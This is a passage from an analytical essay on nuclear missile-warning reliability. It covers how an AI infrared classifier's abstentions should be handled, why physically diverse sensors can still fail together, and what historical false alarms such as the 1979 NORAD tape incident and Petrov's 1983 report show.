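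An abstention is not evidence against a launch, and a distinction Turner drew helps to explain why. He called an event detected by one system "unverified" if a second system should have detected it too but did not, and "unverifiable" if it was outside the second system's view. When the classifier abstains, the infrared sensor has detected something and only the interpretation is missing, so the abstention fits neither description. The event's time and position may still be good enough to match it to a radar track, although a match shows only that something hot was in the right place.

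US missile warning already has procedures that keep a sensor in use when the equipment behind it fails. In one that Hayes quotes, called "voice tell", people at a sensor site read out event data in a set format if the data lines or the central computers stop working. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes a human check from the days of Strategic Air Command, a bomber and missile command that the Air Force disbanded in 1992. Sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically, and NORAD's command director then contacted the sensor sites at once to judge whether the threat was valid. Both procedures rely on people to relay or judge sensor data, though neither was designed for a classifier that abstains.

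If the classifiers in both chains abstained and a second reader with the same error rates took over in each, the probability of a false confirmation would be 0.0009 and the probability of a missed attack would be 0.0975. That is worse than normal, but two readers would still have to agree to confirm an attack.

### Why a low abstention rate is not enough

How the rule treats abstentions can matter even when they are rare. Suppose the classifier abstains on 5 percent of attacks and 5 percent of harmless events. If abstention means "no launch", the overall probability of a missed attack more than doubles, from 0.0396 to about 0.088. With the second reader, the probability rises only to about 0.041.

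The average also assumes that abstentions are random, which might not be true in a real attack. Turner's imaginary system counted launches over five minutes and gave a warning when the count reached 11. If it had a 70 percent chance of detecting each launch, it would warn of a 20-missile attack about 95 percent of the time. Suppose a classifier in that system abstained on a random 5 percent of launches and the system ignored those launches. The chance of counting each launch would fall to 66.5 percent, and by Turner's figures the warning probability would still be slightly above 90 percent. But if all 20 missiles were of a new type and the classifier abstained on every one, the count would stay at zero.

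### Could the radar decide alone?

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still prefer to trust the radar alone when the infrared classifier abstains. The radar measures a path, which is better evidence of an attack than a bright spot. In the example, the radar alone misses 2 percent of attacks, while the radar and second reader together miss 6.9 percent, because a rule that requires both to agree also misses any attack that the second reader misses.

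The drawback of using the radar alone is that false confirmations are 33 times as common as with the second reader. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews operate the infrared satellites. Ten a shift, with three shifts a day, is about 11,000 launches a year, not counting fires and other hot spots. A classifier might plausibly abstain on 500 harmless events a year. At the rates in the example, the radar alone would falsely confirm five of them a year, compared with one in about seven years with the second reader.

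The strength of the evidence differs just as much. A launch report from the radar alone multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.98/0.01, or 98. Agreement between the radar and the second reader multiplies them by about 3,100. If one in 10,000 of the events on which the classifier abstains were a real attack, a warning from the radar alone would have about a 1 percent chance of being right, and a warning from both would have about a 24 percent chance. Even a 24 percent chance is a poor basis for launching nuclear weapons, though it would certainly justify alerting officials.

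Turner calculated false-warning rates for three hypothetical systems, each producing two false warnings a year. If a warning from any one system was enough, there were six false warnings a year in total. If a second system had to corroborate it within ten minutes, there was one every 31 years with the looser of his two corroboration thresholds and one every 4,200 years with the stricter. He assumed that false detections by different systems were independent, but warned elsewhere in the paper that they might not be.

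In some circumstances, the radar alone would be the better choice. Moving from the second reader to the radar alone raises the probability of a false confirmation on a harmless event by 0.0097 and lowers the probability of missing a real attack by 0.049. If *M* is the harm from a missed attack and *F* the harm from a false confirmation, the radar alone does less expected harm when the odds of a real attack, multiplied by *M*/*F*, exceed 0.0097/0.049, or about 0.2. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false confirmation, the radar alone is better at odds above about 1 to 50. The odds that an unexplained hot spot is a real attack are far lower than that on an ordinary day, but they could be that high in a war between nuclear powers.

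The same calculation for normal operation, with both classifiers answering, gives a limit of about 0.5. Someone who puts the probability of an attack above that limit should prefer the radar alone, even when the infrared classifier is working. This is an argument against requiring two sensors in a crisis, and it has little to do with abstention. The radar may also be late or have no view of the missile's path, and then a rule that relies on it alone has no data when it is needed.

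A third independent chain would make this choice much easier. If the rule required any two of three chains to agree and one abstained, the other two could still satisfy it, with the same error rates as the ordinary two-chain system. The United States has no third kind of sensor that routinely confirms a missile before it arrives, so an abstention leaves only one chain to confirm an attack.

### Is a weaker second reader worth having?

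The second reader in the example has three times the classifier's false-launch rate and more than twice its miss rate, so giving it the hardest events seems backwards.

But the classifier's low error rates apply only to the events it answers. If it follows Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.05 for abstaining, and its probabilities are right, its best guess on any event it declines has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and possibly as much as 50 percent. Suppose the designers forced it to guess on these events, and it was wrong about a quarter of the attacks and a quarter of the non-attacks. The probability of a false confirmation would be 0.0025 and that of a missed attack 0.265, both far higher than with the second reader.

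The objection is stronger if the second reader finds the same events hard. The rates of 0.03 and 0.05 have to hold for the events on which the classifier abstains, and a reader who achieves them on ordinary events may do much worse on these. With rates of 0.15 and 0.20, for instance, the probability of a false confirmation would be 0.0015 and the probability of a missed attack would be 0.216. If testing showed that the second reader did no better on these events than the classifier's own guess, passing them on would waste time, and the designers should make the classifier abstain less often.

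A reader can be worse at interpreting plumes and still do better on these events, because it may have information the classifier lacks. SI 534-16 has separate categories for launches the United States plans or knows about through cooperation with other countries. An analyst with the launch schedule could quickly settle some cases in which a satellite launcher and a missile look alike. The schedule would not help with an object nobody has seen before, and an attacker could time a launch to match a scheduled one.

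Speed is a more serious problem. Hruby and Miller doubt that people could always reach independent results in the time available, or notice the AI's errors. McDonnell and colleagues write that operators who rely on AI for long periods can lose the skill to work without it. An analyst who reads only the few events the classifier declines would practice rarely and only on hard cases.

The infrared sensors report before the radar does, which leaves time for a second reader if the infrared classifier abstains. Turner pointed out that a rule requiring corroboration can be no faster than the slower system, so speeding up the faster one gains nothing. By the same logic, the second reader can examine the infrared data while the missile is still below the radar's horizon without delaying confirmation. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave almost no time for this, and an abstention in the radar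 chain would come too late to benefit.

Turner also proposed a "check-back" rule, which suits an abstention well. When the later system reports an attack, someone searches the earlier system's records for activity too weak to trigger a warning at the time. The search can use a lower threshold than a first warning because it has to support an existing report. In his example of three systems that all had to agree, lowering the corroboration threshold from 11 launches to 8 raised the warning probability from 0.857 to 0.996.

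A second reader could do the same with the infrared data once a radar track appeared. If a lower threshold changed the reader's false-launch rate to 0.10 and miss rate to 0.02, the probability of a missed attack would return to the normal 0.0396. The probability of a false confirmation would be 0.001, ten times the normal figure but a tenth of that for the radar alone. This calculation still assumes that the two chains' errors are independent. A reader who knows about the radar track may be more inclined to find an attack in the infrared data, and the probability of a false confirmation would then be higher than 0.001.

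## Why different physics does not guarantee independent errors

Most of the false-confirmation figures in the last section came from multiplying the infrared chain's error rate by the radar chain's. That is correct only if the two chains' errors are independent. The usual reason for believing they are is that the sensors rely on different physics, but different physics does not guarantee independent errors.

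Two sensors are physically diverse if they respond to different physical effects, such as heat and reflected radio pulses. Inspecting the equipment is enough to confirm this. Two chains' errors are statistically independent if learning that one chain is wrong about an event does not change the probability that the other is wrong too, so that the probability of both being wrong is the product of their separate error probabilities. Independence also depends on which events the chains encounter, so inspecting the equipment cannot establish it. The same satellite and radar could make unrelated errors in a quiet year and closely related ones in a war.

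### What different physics achieves

Because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, many errors in one do not affect the other. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look bright to a satellite, but it produces no radar echo, and a worn-out radar transmitter has no effect on the satellite. Faking an attack would require both a convincing plume and an object on a matching path, which is nearly as hard as launching a missile.

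Different inputs also make designers less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, discuss a safety system with two programs, one that reads temperature and one that reads pressure, either of which can order a shutdown. Because the two design teams are solving different problems, there is a good chance that their programs will contain different faults. They consider this sound engineering.

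They deny that using different physical measurements makes the programs' failures independent. In their example, each demand on the system is a pair of readings, one temperature and one pressure. Even if the programs have so little in common that, for any given pair, the failure of one reveals nothing about whether the other fails, their failures over all demands are guaranteed to be independent only if temperature and pressure are unrelated. In a real plant they are related, because the same accident affects both.

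In missile warning, the radar and infrared readings are related by design because both have to concern the same event. Anything unusual about that event may confuse both sensor chains.

### The product plus the covariance

Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the infrared chain reports a launch on a particular harmless event *x*, and *b*(*x*) the same probability for the radar chain. Their averages over all harmless events are *A* and *B*. If the chains err independently on each particular event, the probability of a false confirmation is the average of *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*), which works out as

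P(both wrong) = *A* × *B* + cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is the average of (*a*(*x*) − *A*) × (*b*(*x*) − *B*). It is positive if events that are harder than average for infrared also tend to be harder than average for radar, and negative if they tend to be easier for radar. Multiplying the two average rates gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the covariance can matter. An event is odd for a chain if it is so unusual that the chain makes far more mistakes on it. Suppose that 1 percent of harmless events are odd for each chain, and that each chain's false-launch rate is 0.001 on ordinary events and 0.1 on odd ones. Each chain's average rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199. If the errors were independent, the probability of a false confirmation would be 0.00199², or about 0.000004.

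Suppose the same events are odd for both chains. On those events, the probability of a false confirmation is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and on ordinary events it is 0.000001. The overall probability is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.0001. That is 25 times what would be expected if the errors were independent, although neither chain has become less accurate. Over 11,000 harmless events a year, roughly the number of launches that Hayes's figure for Buckley implies, independent errors would produce one false confirmation every 23 years, but the true rate would be about one a year.

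Positive covariance has the opposite effect on missed attacks. The rule misses an attack if either chain misses it, so it misses fewer when the chains miss the same ones. In the last section's example, the share of attacks missed would fall from 3.96 percent to 2 percent if the two chains' misses always coincided.

The formula assumes that the chains err independently on each event. If they share a component, such as a learned model, even that assumption may not hold, and false confirmations could be more common still.

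### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Much of the theory of joint failure comes from research on software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Its supporters hoped that programs written independently would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two programs are drawn at random, both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

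P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

When each input is as hard for one program as for the other, the covariance equals the variance of *θ*. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if *θ* is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, programs written by teams that never communicate will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to have failed too.

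Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25, but it is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The probability is higher because both coins are subject to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

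The discrepancy can be far larger when failures are rare. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no program fails on about 99 percent of inputs, and only one program in ten fails on even the hardest inputs. The average failure probability is 0.0002. A majority vote among five programs reduces it by a factor of about 100, but would reduce it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, when five would be enough with independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee chose these numbers for illustration because they had no data on how difficulty varies in practice.

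Hardware behaves in much the same way. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model that R. P. Hughes published in 1987, in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type and needs only one. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, and the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case where a tenth of environments stop every pump and the rest stop none, the second pump doesn't make the system any more reliable.

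In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes two supposedly separate units fail together. Littlewood cites data from a 1981 engineering guide on how often a failure in one channel comes with a failure in the others from a common cause. The figures ranged from 7 to 40 percent. In the example with shared odd events, the radar is wrong on about 5 percent of the events that the infrared chain gets wrong, which is not extreme by that standard. But the guide covered redundant hardware in general, and two sensors that use different physics should do better than two identical pumps.

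### Making one version's hard cases easy for the other

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs differ only by chance. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs that differ on purpose, for instance because each team is required to use a different programming language or testing method. Each method of development then has its own difficulty function. The probability of joint failure is again the product of the average failure rates plus a covariance, but this covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

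In the numerical example, if no event is odd for both chains, the covariance is slightly negative, and the probability of a false confirmation falls only from about 0.000004 to 0.000003. Complete overlap raised it to 0.0001. When both error rates are small, their product is already close to zero, so a negative covariance can't lower the probability by much, but a positive one can increase it many times over.

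Diversity can still help when the covariance is positive. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that two programs built by different methods should on average fail together less often than two built by the same method, if the individual programs are equally reliable. By the same reasoning, an infrared satellite paired with a radar should produce fewer false confirmations than two infrared satellites of similar quality. Equal reliability matters because a very different but much worse second sensor could make the pair worse overall.

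A third chain would not necessarily solve the problem. According to the review, a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method when two of three programs must work. The last section's argument for a third chain holds only if that chain is independent of the other two.

Nobody has a good way to show in advance that the covariance is negative, or even zero. Littlewood and Miller calculated it for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the review describes the negative case as rather contrived. For two programs that read different physical quantities, Littlewood and colleagues see "a strong possibility of positive correlation" and want the assessor to estimate it. They say this may be as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system directly, because it requires observing enough joint failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The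 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence used a problem similar to missile warning. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threatening object, and signal whether to launch an interceptor.

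The students wrote 27 versions, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases. Each case required 241 results, and a version failed a case if any of them differed from the reference program's.

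Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, including six that never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times in a million. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

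Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 180 degrees at one of them, and forgot that the angle could also be zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities.

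Redundancy still helped a great deal. Three-version systems that decided by majority had an average failure rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for a single version. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had promoted N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the task was too small to allow much diversity and the testing was inadequate, and they said a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only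 one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Independence is a claim about failures, and they found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested it. A separate group, led by Eckhardt and including John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested it with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 simulated inputs. That group also rejected independence, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

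Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, though we know their critics' side mostly through what Knight and Leveson chose to present. A more disciplined process might well reduce shared faults, but nobody in the dispute produced data showing that it made failures independent. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics suggested. They limited their conclusion to the program they had tested and did not say N-version programming was useless.

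Mark Joseph, a critic of Knight and Leveson, argued that a system of several versions gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. If they make different errors, the voter finds no majority and gives no answer. Knight and Leveson counted that as a failure too, because otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Similarly, a warning classifier that abstains avoids a wrong verdict but still hasn't determined whether there is an attack.

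The experiment tested 27 programs that processed the same radar data, not different sensors. A satellite and a radar should have less in common than those programs did. But the infrared chain relies on geometry to locate a plume, and the radar chain relies on it to work out where an object is going, so programmers on both could make the same kind of mistake. The 2001 review makes the same distinction. Different physics is a good way to reduce related failures in the sensors and transmission lines, but it does not guarantee that design faults in the processing will be independent.

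Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The lower cost does not necessarily make the versions more independent.

### How reliable the radar is when the infrared classifier abstains

For a fallback, the radar's average error rate matters less than its error rate given abstention, which is how often the radar chain is wrong on events where the infrared classifier abstains. As with the second reader in the last section, the radar's accuracy has to hold on those events.

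Suppose the infrared classifier in the numerical example abstains on every harmless event that is odd for infrared and on 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones. It abstains on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099 of harmless events, or about 1.1 percent, and 91 percent of its abstentions are on odd events. If the odd events are all odd for the radar too, the radar's false-launch rate given abstention is 0.91 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.001, or about 9.1 percent.

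The result depends heavily on how many odd events the two chains share. The table's last column uses the previous section's figure of 500 abstentions a year on harmless events and assumes that the radar decides alone.

| Infrared chain's odd events that are also odd for radar | False confirmation if both chains always answer | Radar's false-launch rate given abstention | False launch reports in 500 abstentions |
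|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 9.1% | 46 |
| A tenth | 0.000013 | 1.0% | 5 |
| One in a hundred (independent) | 0.000004 | 0.2% | 1 |
| None | 0.000003 | 0.1% | About 0.5 |

One in a hundred of all events is odd for the radar. If oddness is independent, the same fraction of the infrared chain's odd events is also odd for the radar. Abstentions are then unrelated to radar errors, and the radar's error rate after an abstention stays at its average of 0.2 percent. The rate is about 46 times the average if all of the infrared chain's odd events are also odd for the radar, and still five times the average if only a tenth are.

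If the classifier abstained at random, the radar's error rate would stay at 0.2 percent, however many events were difficult for both. The rate rises because the classifier is good at recognising events it cannot handle. If the radar cannot handle them either, then the better the classifier gets at singling them out, the harder the set of events it leaves to the radar.

A second reader of the infrared data would still help. If it had the 3 percent false-launch rate used in the last section, and its errors were unrelated to the radar's, the 46 false reports a year would fall to between one and two. They would fall less if the second reader also made more errors on unusual events.

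### Novelty in one sensor and novelty in the event

Whether the radar can be trusted after the classifier abstains depends on what made the event unusual. The cause may affect only what one sensor detects, or it may be a property of the event itself. There are no public data on how often each happens in missile warning, so the entries below are judgments about how such events would probably appear.

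| Event | To the infrared chain | To the radar chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight glinting off high cloud | Odd: bright, but not a plume | Nothing to detect |
| Debris from a satellite that has broken up | Little heat to detect | Odd: many objects on scattered paths |
| First flight of a new satellite launcher | Odd: unfamiliar plume | Usually an ordinary path to orbit |
| New missile that also flies an unusual path | Odd: unfamiliar plume | Odd: unfamiliar path |
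| Mass attack | Odd: many plumes close together | Odd: many objects to track at once |

Radar works best as a fallback when the bright spot is sun glint. The infrared classifier may be unable to identify the spot, but glint should not cause the radar to report a missile. If a radar covers the path that a missile from that place would take and reports none, that is good evidence that nothing was launched. Radar is nearly as useful for a new satellite launcher that flies like older ones, though it could misidentify the launcher if its path resembled a missile's.

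An unfamiliar missile is a much harder case. The infrared classifier may abstain because the missile has a new kind of motor, and the missile may then glide or manoeuvre in a way that the radar chain's software was not designed to handle. In a mass attack, every missile could be a familiar type, but neither chain would have processed so many at once.

The radar is probably a better fallback against false alarms than against missed attacks. Many of the harmless events on which an infrared classifier abstains will be reflections, fires and other things that do not look like missiles on radar. A real attack on which it abstains is more likely to involve a new weapon or an unprecedented number of missiles, and either could cause radar errors too. Suppose the radar misses 1 percent of familiar attacks and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. It could correctly dismiss thousands of reflections over many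 years, then miss three in ten of the attacks on which the infrared classifier abstained because the missile was new.

An attacker can also influence how often radar and infrared errors coincide, even though it can't make sunlight confuse a radar. A country that develops a new missile chooses its motor, its path and how many to launch together. An error rate measured on unusual events that occurred by accident is therefore a poor guide to errors in an attack designed to be unfamiliar.

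The infrared classifier's novelty detector cannot always tell these cases apart. In the earlier example, a brightness reading of 30 was far outside the training data, but it could have come from a reflection or a new kind of rocket. Movement would help, since a reflection does not climb and accelerate as a missile does. If a separate novelty detector in the radar chain found nothing unusual about the object's path, we could also be somewhat more confident in the radar's result.

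## What past false alarms show about faults behind the sensors

A second kind of sensor can expose an error only if its data reach the people judging the attack without passing through the faulty part of the system. Between November 1979 and June 1980, faults in NORAD's computers and communications equipment put non-existent missiles on US warning screens four times, although no satellite or radar had detected an attack. Other false alarms began with one sensor's error, or with a real rocket that somebody misread. The cross-check between infrared and radar works differently for each of these three causes.

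### How warning data reached the command posts

Four command posts assessed missile warnings in 1980: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. After that summer's false alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described how data reached each post.

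The infrared satellites and Pave Paws, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also analysed these data and sent its results to the other three, so their duty officers could compare two separate computations. The remaining radars reported only to NORAD, including the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which would have been the first radar system to detect ICBMs. An officer at SAC could therefore check a NORAD report of an ICBM attack against the satellites' own data, but not against those radars' own data.

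The posts discussed doubtful reports in conferences at three levels. Duty officers evaluated a detection in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference and could take steps to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

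### Exercise data in the live system, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live computer system at NORAD's operations centre. The system displayed a mass missile raid and automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained what followed in a memorandum to President Carter dated 20 November. Odom (1979), a White House military aide, recommended in *NORAD False Alarm* that Carter read the memorandum, "if only for the record".

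By Brown's account, the operations staff could not tell at once that the attack was false and began the usual alerting and verification. Officials at SAC and the Pentagon had data coming directly from sensors, and in less than sixty seconds they noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Inconsistencies appeared at NORAD after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning centre was in contact with radar sites, which detected no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

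Radar and infrared sensors were both available, and neither detected an attack. This was persuasive evidence of a false alarm because the sensors were known to be working and either kind should have detected an attack that large. Agreement among the command posts would have been very weak evidence of a real attack, since the same computer had sent the false data to all of them.

Some aircraft had taken off by then, including the president's airborne command post and, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, ten interceptors. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) instead reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert and that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, came within a minute of recommending retaliation. Brown wrote much closer to the event, though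 he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* records that Carter wrote "a serious mistake" on a memorandum from Brown and complained that he should have heard at once.

Hartinger (1980), writing as NORAD's commander to the Air Force chief of staff, said that four months of work had not reproduced the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though the usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility that cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. The move dealt with stray test data, but the next fault was somewhere else.

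### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the summer of 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different posts received messages reporting different numbers of missiles.

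The equipment handled the data only after NORAD's computers had analysed them, and NORAD's own screens got their data by another route. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a second memorandum from Brown to Carter, points out that no false missile ever appeared on those screens. NORAD's officers also could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

The first failure, on 28 May, displayed 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The second, early on 3 June, lasted much longer. The times below come from Brown's memorandum.

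| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and soon 220 ICBMs that have supposedly landed already |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
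| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC called NORAD about the first missiles, and NORAD said it had no sign of any. Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers.

Ending the alert took longer than recognising the error, and the alert lasted slightly longer than an ICBM's flight. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

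On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. A program NORAD had installed to stop false messages failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD said immediately that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says it stayed below that level. Hart and Goldwater also leave it off their list, so GAO was probably wrong.

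On both days, SAC's screen showed about 2,000 missiles as detected by BMEWS, the radar system that had no direct line to SAC. Officers there could not check the radar data directly, but they could ask NORAD and check the satellite data, which should have shown 2,000 launches if the attack was real. If the chip had been in equipment that also carried the satellite data, having two kinds of sensor would not have protected SAC, even though they rely on different physics.

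The incidents suggest that a fault in a processor handling data from both radar and infrared sensors can defeat the protection that their different physics provides, and that direct access to the sensors or their sites restores it. The Air Force seems to have drawn the same lesson. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's version. The command posts also got continuously open voice circuits, and NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages.

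### Errors that began at one sensor

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated dozens of incoming missiles. NORAD went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News, before officials realized that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. If a radar sends pulses more often than that, it can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object far too close, which is probably what happened. The United States had no operational infrared warning satellites in 1960, so NORAD could not check the radar against a second kind of sensor. A working infrared satellite would have helped, because the moon does not produce a missile plume.

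The reverse happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more, probably because sunlight was reflecting off high cloud. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, and later explained that he would have expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Missiles from the United States would have stayed below the horizon of Soviet radars for many minutes, so Petrov had to judge the report before the radars could check it. The radars later detected nothing, which supported his judgment.

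A radar error also led to a threat assessment conference in the United States. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Odom took the call at four in the morning and found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. US satellites covered the Pacific and should have detected the plume of a real launch, but with so little time, officials convened the conference on the radar report alone.

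### Real rockets that looked like attacks

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar tracked a research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the warning crews had not received it, and the rocket's early flight resembled that of a missile from a US submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended once further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

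Russia had infrared satellites, but it had built them mainly to watch US missile fields, so the lack of an infrared report of a launch from Norway would have meant little. Better satellites might have made things worse, because the rocket had a real plume and an infrared report of it would have confirmed the radar's report. People could still have mistaken the launch for an attack, even with both sensors working correctly.

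A US alarm on 15 March 1980 had the same cause. The Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its crews. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. An infrared classifier would have been right to abstain on the Norwegian rocket, and a radar that confirmed only that a missile was in flight, without showing where it was heading, would not have resolved the doubt.

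### How often warnings went further

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's counts of conferences over seven years. Routine conferences dealt with plainly harmless detections and with changes to the sensors. Evaluation conferences dealt with detections that might have threatened North America.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
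|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The duty officers were evidently good at dismissing harmless detections. They evaluated 999 possible threats, about one every two and a half days, and only six conferences reached the next level. Marsh attributes the rising numbers to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so they do not necessarily mean that the system was getting worse.

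Marsh also writes that in every threat assessment conference the sensor site had no indication of a launch. That fits 9 November and 3 June, but not Mount Hebo, where the site's own radar produced the false report, or 15 March, when the missiles were real.

Faults behind the sensors were rare but disproportionately serious. NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment might produce false information two or three times a year, which implies about four such faults between January 1979 and June 1980. Over the same 18 months, the duty officers held about 3,850 missile display conferences, nearly all of them about detections or sensor changes. The faults led to two threat assessment conferences, as did the detections and sensor changes. The numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, and nobody had kept records of the computer faults. Still, the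 difference makes sense, because a false message from a warning computer already has the form of an attack, while a fire would resemble a missile only by chance.

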